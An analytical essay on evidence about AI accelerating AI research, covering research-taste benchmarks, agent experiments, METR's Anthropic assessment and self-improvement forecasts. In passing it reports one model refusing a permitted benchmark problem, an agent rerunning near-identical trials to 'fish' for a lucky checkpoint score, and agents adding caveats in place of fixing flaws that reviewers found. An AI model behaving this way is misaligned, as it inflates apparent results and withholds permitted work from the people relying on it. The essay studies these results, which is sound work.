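The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight problems and the multiplier often differs between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored every model on the other seven, Opus 5.5's multiplier barely changed, at 2.25.

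They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). At the newer pace, it would grow 16-fold in a year, whereas the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Growth models can treat better choice of experiments as a one-time gain. On these problems the gain has come repeatedly, totaling about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. The gains must eventually stop, because some minimum number of experiments is needed even when they are chosen perfectly, but TasteVal has not yet shown what that minimum is.

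Because the experiments run one after another, a higher multiplier also shortens the wait for results. On the same hardware, a researcher with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score in half the chip time, and so waits half as long. A company with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test how much chip time taste saves in that case. They think the multiplier probably grows faster for parallel experiments.

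### Reaching the expert's score and passing it

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the same runs by final score alone, ignoring how much chip time each researcher took to reach it, and the results look much less dramatic. They set a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best expert's final score at 1. On this scale, the leading models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant break in December 2025.

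Both trends can be true at once, because most of the progress on a problem comes early. Suppose an expert reaches 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but after 40 hours it scores only 1.1. With the same curve, doubling the multiplier three more times would raise the final score to 1.4. Exponential savings in experiments would then produce steady, modest gains in results.

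The multiplier is the right measure of how far thinking can replace experiments. But a company wouldn't stop when it matched the score of last year's best expert. It would use the chip time it had saved to raise the score further, and the final scores suggest that further gains have not become easier as quickly as matching the expert has. This fits the phase argument's claim that extra thinking yields less and less, but not a stall, because the final scores kept rising on a fixed budget.

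The test also covers only a narrow kind of "taste", because it leaves out choosing problems, which many researchers would call the larger part of taste. The eight problems need only one chip, and scoring an answer usually takes less than ten minutes, so feedback is much faster and cleaner than when developing a leading model.

To test how much the clean feedback matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt this version, and their performance might have fallen just as much.

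None of the 540 official solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The better runs mostly combined known methods. The experts invented nothing either: 72% of their solutions combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed an existing method. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can't invent, because trying to invent a method may not improve results when the limit is forty hours on one chip.

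The transcripts suggest that the models still waste experiments. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

A researcher who could predict a result wouldn't need the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs and asked them to predict each score. The best predictions have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, that the score will be the same as last time, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, so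 better prediction of scores probably explains only part of the recent savings.

### What the multiplier does to the 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by 9%, short of the 15% needed, but they left research taste for later work. On TasteVal, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 index points since December 2025. Each point is therefore worth about 15% more experimental compute, or between 8% and 22% given the uncertainty in the trend.

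This does not settle the matter, because it raises only the experimental part of research effort, and only for experiments that AI directs. Jaffe and Sherburn find that if AI did all of a company's research, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider for the other main input, the return to better AI researchers. If people still received a third of research spending, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

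Together, the spending estimates for OpenAI by Epoch AI and by Ho and Whitfill put a third of spending on people and about 60% on experiments, which is on the wrong side of that line. But the estimates cover 2024 and 2025, and companies have since moved a good deal of computing to running AI researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that includes research taste. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%. They call both exercises naive extrapolations, because both assume that taste improves as fast in company research as on eight small problems. Even so, the jump shows how much such forecasts depend on a number that forecasters used to choose by judgement.

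### A problem that people have already worked over

TasteVal's problems were new, so easy improvements were still available, whereas AI companies have spent years refining their training methods. METR (2026) therefore tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes.

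METR's measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and people would achieve more on a larger one. The budget covers experiments as well as wages or the cost of running the model.

To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific entrants and had an AI model judge the effort behind each record. After METR corrected for the AI's tendency to guess low, both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026, gave each up to 32 chips and spent up to $10,000 per run.

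Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of the human work needed for a 1% improvement. If that cost is $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

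The agents spent heavily on experiments, which took 70% to 90% of the money in most cases, or $7,000 to $9,000 for a run that used its whole budget. The two human entrants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all the records they set, 25 between them. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR blames part of the agents' waste on its own set-up, which kept the chips available to them at all times. Still, this result is nearly the reverse of TasteVal's, where the best models needed fewer experiments than people did.

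METR also found that as entrants cut the record training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% reduction took about the same amount of work. In the law of idea production, this means that ideas were not getting harder to find, which counts against the premise that thinking yields less and less. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the evidence is two people's memories and an AI's guesses. Still, the entrants halved the training time on unchanged hardware, so their progress did not depend on a new instrument.

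### Apples within reach

Agents that find cheap improvements quickly and then stop are what Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, would expect. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and can reach everything. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

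λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH).

Here H and A are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and h and a are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples.

Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money. If a is 1 and h is 0.1 per $1,000, the robot and the person would get these results working alone.

| Amount spent | Apples picked by the robot | Apples picked by people |
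|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The robot stays ahead until spending reaches about $3,400, its expenditure horizon. After $10,000 it has picked nearly everything it can reach, so running it again achieves almost nothing. So even if one agent is worth a week of a researcher's time, a second may add less than another week.

Progress in this model comes in jumps. Each new generation of AI can reach higher, so it clears another layer of branches and then stops, while people carry on at the old rate. Cunningham and Shetty call this a sort of punctuated equilibrium. The record would show the same bursts and stalls as the phase argument, but in this model a better thinker would have ended each stall without any new observation. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, partly because new AI models arrive so often.

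The loop can then sustain itself if enough simple improvements remain for each generation to build a successor that can find harder ones, but it fades if the remaining improvements need deep ideas. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

Newer models seem to keep improving for longer. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The apple-picking model also assumes that progress depends only on effort, and Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that it leaves out the scarcity of experiments. They guess that the main stage of training has relatively few easy improvements, because testing a change at full size is so expensive.

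### Choosing what to find out

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No". His evidence comes from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which an agent must discover a training method as good as one researchers recently published. The agent starts with a working baseline and has to come up with ideas, write code, run trials and decide when to stop.

The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026). Neither model had seen the paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gains. That fell to 15% after adjusting for the extra time its method took to train, and Fable 5 achieved none of the gains.

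The agents had 75 times as many chip hours as a TasteVal researcher, and used some of them to repeat nearly identical training runs until a lucky one scored well. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent that uses its trials this way has probably run out of ideas while it still has experiments left.

Knowing the published method didn't fully solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper during training, did best by rebuilding part of the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the published method and gave up after several disappointing trials. This was a failure of experimental taste in the narrow sense, because the idea was good and the model drew the wrong conclusion from the trials. InnovationEval covers only one discovery so far, so the percentages may depend as much on that method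 as on AI's abilities.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues removed the target score as well. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance of chip time to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

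The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions similar to those of the original researchers, but rejected them based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental changes of direction afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments, and they left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

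Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work and may have favoured their own approach. But the grades weren't close to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The same model has done far better elsewhere. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents running on Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The scores came from public benchmarks, and each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't help. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, so it was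 already close to the best experts.

Since Opus 4.8 took both kinds of test, a lack of general ability can't explain the difference. The tests differed in whether someone had decided in advance what to measure. This supports the view that AI does well where results are easy to check. It gives little support to the phase argument, because the agents that failed had not used all the experiments they were allowed. More capable agents might fix this and then run short of chips, and these tests can't rule that out.

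*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI judges research proposals, which is the closest anyone has come to separately testing how well it chooses problems. AI wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

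With 92 pairs, random error could move that 60% by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance or not so far behind people. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, which is a weak test of being right because nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring every experiment by its result.

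Choosing problems poorly can cancel out much of an AI's skill with experiments. If an AI gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment as people do but picks a worthwhile problem only half as often, its overall advantage is just 15%. For now, companies can avoid that loss by having people choose the problems, but the research then still depends on people.

### The experiment that nobody has run

All these tests compare researchers, and none varies the supply of chips to measure its effect. Ho and Whitfill propose setting compute budgets at random, which would measure that effect. It would also remove the main flaw in the company data, where the firms with the most chips also had the most staff and the best ideas.

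Changing compute alone would show how much experiments are worth, but testing whether labour can replace them would require varying both labour and compute. One group would have the standard amount of each, a second would have 16 times the labour, a third 16 times the compute, and a fourth 16 times both. The researchers running the trial would time how long each group took to reach the same score, so that growing difficulty affected every group equally. If labour and compute have equal weights and larger teams lose no time to coordination, research speeds up by these factors.

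| Elasticity of substitution | 16 times the labour | 16 times the compute | 16 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 16 |

Nobody knows the true weights, but we can test the elasticity without them. If the elasticity is 1, the product of the two separate gains equals the joint gain whatever the weights. With a weight of two thirds on compute, for example, the separate gains are 2.5 and 6.3, and their product is still 16. If the joint gain is larger than the product, the elasticity is below 1. Extra thinkers would then mostly wait for experiments to run, which would support the phase argument's fourth premise. If the joint gain is smaller than the product, the elasticity is above 1, so labour easily replaces experiments and a fixed stock of chips doesn't cap the speed of research.

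Jaffe and Sherburn have run part of this trial. They made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments while keeping the chip budget at 40 hours. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and the cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A full version with AI researchers looks affordable, since six runs of each combination on all eight problems would cost roughly half a million dollars at TasteVal's prices.

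The trial would still leave open whether small experiments are enough. To find out, it could give two groups the same total chip time and have one run many small experiments and the other a few large ones. Each group's best methods would then be tested in a large training run. If the methods from small experiments held up, each gain in algorithmic efficiency would let researchers run more useful experiments on the same chips. If they didn't, progress would be limited by the number of large runs, and getting better at small experiments wouldn't remove that limit. Ho and Whitfill propose scaling experiments for the same purpose, but they don't expect trials to settle everything. Testing a method at the size of the leading models requires enough chips to train one.

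## Measurements inside AI companies

A trial with fixed budgets could separate the effects of labour and compute, whereas a company increases both at once. But a company's records, unlike small tests, can show whether leading models have improved faster since AI began doing much of the research. METR examined such records at Anthropic in late 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and read internal figures on training runs, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team neither used those models nor asked to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its released tools for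 free, mostly to analyse the data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence that outsiders can check comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With released models alone, one could still argue that scores had jumped once, with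 Claude Mythos, and otherwise risen at the old pace.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fit the data about equally well.

The assumption matters so much because an index of this kind has no natural unit. It places models and tasks on one scale, where a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its score. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 in the year after, with most of the later gain coming from very hard tasks. If those tasks are closer together in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, the same test results might show a gain of only 11 points, and the pace would hardly have changed. If they are further apart, the gain might be 29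 points, and the pace would have nearly tripled.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, making their scores a poorer guide to ability. METR couldn't tell from the scores alone which explanation was right. If Anthropic was slow before late 2025, it could also partly have been catching up.

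### How METR judged AI's share

Faster progress can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

That 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement. METR had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major training work on its own, so METR was mostly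 studying people doing research with AI's help.

Readers can't check the judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

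Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated one of Anthropic's own indicators as 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

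Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. This finding bears most directly on the phase argument, and it is better evidence than an outsider's forecast because METR saw internal metrics and Anthropic's own predictions for a future model. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. The company also expects to add many chips over that period, so it is a poor test of what would happen without them.

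### Tadepalli on research compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute, which is used for the trial runs. If AI lets researchers code ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one, the company has good reason to buy the computing power to test all ten.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

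software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, when AI makes labour K times as productive and the price of computing stays the same, the most profitable amount of research compute also rises by a factor of K. If K is 2, the extra labour makes software progress 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, the extra compute makes it 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast, and together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, AI's labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and the compute for 45%.

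If METR's 80% covers both AI's labour and extra research compute, AI's labour accounts for 0.55 × 80% = 44% of Anthropic's acceleration, extra research compute for 36%, and something else for the remaining 20%. On these figures, AI's labour alone would have made progress about 2^0.44 = 1.36 times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

The result depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute, which the company hasn't disclosed. The table is based on the assumption that AI has made labour four times as productive.

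| Growth in research compute | AI labour's share of the joint gain | AI labour's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 times | 81% | 65% |
| 2 times | 71% | 57% |
| 4 times | 55% | 44% |

Tadepalli thinks the bottom row is closest to the truth, because leading companies think constantly about how to divide up their chips. He grants that computing may get more expensive as a company uses more of it, because the company must buy extra chips or take them from training or from customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. That is a steep increase, but it may not be absurd given that chips are in short supply.

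The disagreement is partly about what to count as an effect of AI. Anthropic presumably wouldn't have wanted so many extra trial runs if AI hadn't made ideas so easy to code, so METR could fairly include the effect of those runs. That makes sense when explaining why Anthropic sped up. But extra chips can't count towards self-sustaining acceleration, so Tadepalli is right to separate their effect from AI's when measuring that.

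His formula also gives a rough estimate of what would happen if research compute stopped growing. The pace wouldn't fall straight away, because the company would keep its existing chips. But the company could no longer double the pace by doubling both labour and compute, so labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. If research compute triples each year, it raises total research effort by a factor of 3^0.45 = 1.64 a year. To replace that growth, labour productivity would have to grow by an additional factor of about 2.5 every year.

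If better algorithms added only labour, research on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating only if the returns to research exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8. That is near the top of the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. The threshold would be closer to 1 if small experiments stay informative, but the company data were not enough to determine whether they do.

### Eight times as much code

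Anthropic has also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate the effect on research, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, Kwa estimates that each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is as useful as having every researcher do everything, including thinking and talking, 2.83 times as fast.

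The estimate barely changes with the elasticity. If it is 0.5, researchers would respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work, until coding took only 17% of it. Producing eight times as much code in that time would mean AI had made coding 23 times as fast, and overall output would rise 2.75-fold. If the elasticity is 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, AI would have made coding only 4.8 times as fast, and overall output would rise 2.91-fold. Kwa points out that this similarity is partly luck, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when code output grows by a factor close to e², or about 7.4.

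Doubts about the code itself weaken Kwa's estimate more. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower his figure to between 2.3 and 2.7. It may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's range to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers might also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a visual map of a project's tasks, because it now takes so little effort.

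Kwa settles on about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too much on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's simplest formula gives only a 1.6-fold increase in output.

With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra compute, even the unadjusted 2.83 would make research only 1.77 times as fast. This may be why Anthropic reported in April that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the company's progress, even though its engineers were merging code at a rate that seemed to show a much larger speedup.

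### What staff report

Surveys give larger numbers and are harder to trust. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week still has to wait for the result, and the result may be useless.

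People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) thinks developers probably do work faster with the newer tools, but its attempt to repeat the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR paid participants less than before, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

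Careful wording lowers self-reported gains but doesn't make them reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but at most a twofold gain in the value of their work. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These answers are consistent with steady improvement, though respondents had to recall the 2025 figure a year later. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

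OpenAI has published a count of the work its agents do. In mid-August, its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, Tunguz (2026) suggests that the figure may simply reflect a computer running for 24 hours while a person works for eight. The figure measures effort, so an agent that spends all night on a worthless experiment raises it as much as one that spends the night finding a better training method. The figure is still some evidence that AI supplies a large amount of research labour at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic.

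### Public scores before the doubling

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in public benchmark scores. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores on each of four measures, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity by a definite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the later scores.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fit the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, from a benchmark that gives models only five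 attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

This acceleration began in 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research. A new training method can evidently double the pace of progress without much self-improvement, which is a reason for caution about METR's 80%. The timing is also relevant to the phase argument, because progress came in a burst after a new method. But companies built that method from algorithms and a lot of computing, without a new instrument for observing the world.

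The three Epoch AI measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR's result for Anthropic has the same limitation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so public models may also become a worse guide.

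### What people expected

Forecasts made before the acceleration are a useful check, because nobody could have adjusted them to fit it. In 2025, METR ran a small pilot study of forecasts about AI speeding up AI research. Introducing the results in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR wrote that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects "in under a decade". It also wrote that some economic models predicted a dramatic increase in the pace of progress, and that developers should prepare for one.

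If METR is right, more recent forecasts by people who study AI progress closely also underestimated how soon AI would matter to research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. But if Tadepalli's accounting is correct, the forecasters may have been right about the size of the gains from AI labour, since his figure of 1.36 is only just above Greenblatt's range.

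### Cotra's extrapolation and Lambert's losses

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, responded the day after it was published. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that a doubled pace implies a much larger gain in labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the growth and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for total growth to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

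Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiments count equally and experiments don't speed up, labour productivity must rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that the productivity gain is now about 10 times, and notes that this is close to the 12 times in the staff polls.

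The match is less impressive because Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its old path, which Tadepalli disputes. If research compute had grown in step with labour productivity, a gain of 2 to 3 times in each would have been enough at the start. That is close to Kwa's 2.5, even without the emoji votes.

Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, because better AI makes researchers faster still. She writes that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A simple example, not her own model, shows how the timeline can be so short. Suppose the pace of progress has already doubled, and doubles again each time the company completes a year's worth of progress at the original pace. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the infinite series of doublings takes one year in total. If each doubling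 instead requires two years' worth of progress, the series takes two years. If the requirement starts at two years' worth and doubles each time, every doubling takes a year, and there is no singularity.

We can't tell from METR's index result which of these is right. It compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after, and either a single speed-up or the beginning of a runaway would produce a difference between them. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 as newer models came in may be a sign that the pace is still increasing, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A runaway would also require each round, including the training of the new model, to be shorter than the last.

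Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks self-improvement is real but lossy. In his view, AI becomes central to building the next model, but part of each gain is lost, for example because many agents working together repeat each other's work or run short of computing power.

Arithmetic shows that a lossy loop could produce the doubling that METR found. Let s be the strength of the loop, so that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI useful enough to bring about a further improvement of s%. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, algorithmic progress eventually settles at

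1 / (1 − s)

times the pace it would have had without AI's help. A loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and one with a strength of two thirds triples it. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 0.56, which falls short of the threshold of 15% per index point, would make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast. Only at a strength of 1 does the formula break down and acceleration sustain itself.

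A doubled pace is about what one would expect from a fairly strong feedback loop in which each round of improvement still leads to a smaller one. Lambert's view fits the measurements without further assumptions, while Cotra's requires the loop to have strengthened since they were taken, or to strengthen soon. That is plausible, because the best models' skill at choosing experiments has grown quickly on TasteVal. The two views differ most about what would happen if hiring and chip purchases stopped. Progress would gradually slow down if the loop's strength were below 1, because the loop would only amplify growth that comes from outside, but it would keep accelerating if the strength were above 1.

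### A doubled pace and the phase argument

If AI research already spent most of its time waiting for observations that more thinking couldn't speed up, adding AI labour should have made little difference to its pace. METR's assessment is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the phase argument's fourth premise, which treats AI research as being like astronomy. This evidence depends on METR's judgement of AI's share, but even Tadepalli's lower figure implies that AI labour has a real effect.

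Tadepalli's figure is also consistent with a weaker form of the premise. One Anthropic researcher told METR that ideas and compute now hold the work back, and code no longer does. If so, easier coding has shifted the wait to the trial runs, and Anthropic has shortened that wait by using more chips. Research would still depend on experiments, but a company can run more of them whenever it can get the hardware, while astronomers can't produce more supernovae to observe.

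The doubling also doesn't rule out a later stall. Under the phase argument, we should expect bursts as well as stalls, and a year of fast progress could be a burst started by a new method in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI were important. The models improved on tasks with clear answers, where researchers can get new results in hours. METR has much less evidence about open-ended work, and none about tasks that need measurements from outside the data centre.

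Better records could settle part of this without another eleven-week visit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. With a few years of those figures, economists could look for periods when research compute grew slowly while AI's share of the work kept rising. If models kept improving faster during such a period, thinking would have replaced experiments on the scale that an intelligence explosion requires. If progress slowed whenever chips became scarcer, the doubling of 2026 would look more like the result of buying much more hardware.

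## Data and hardware that must come from outside the data centre

METR measured Anthropic's progress mostly on tasks that a program can grade. To improve at many other skills and to get better chips, AI needs observations from people and factories, which may supply them much more slowly than AI could use them.

### How much past progress came from data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data produced much of the progress that extra computing power can't explain, which forecasters usually credit to better algorithms. Qwen3, a Chinese language model, has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks the main reason is that Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test questions.

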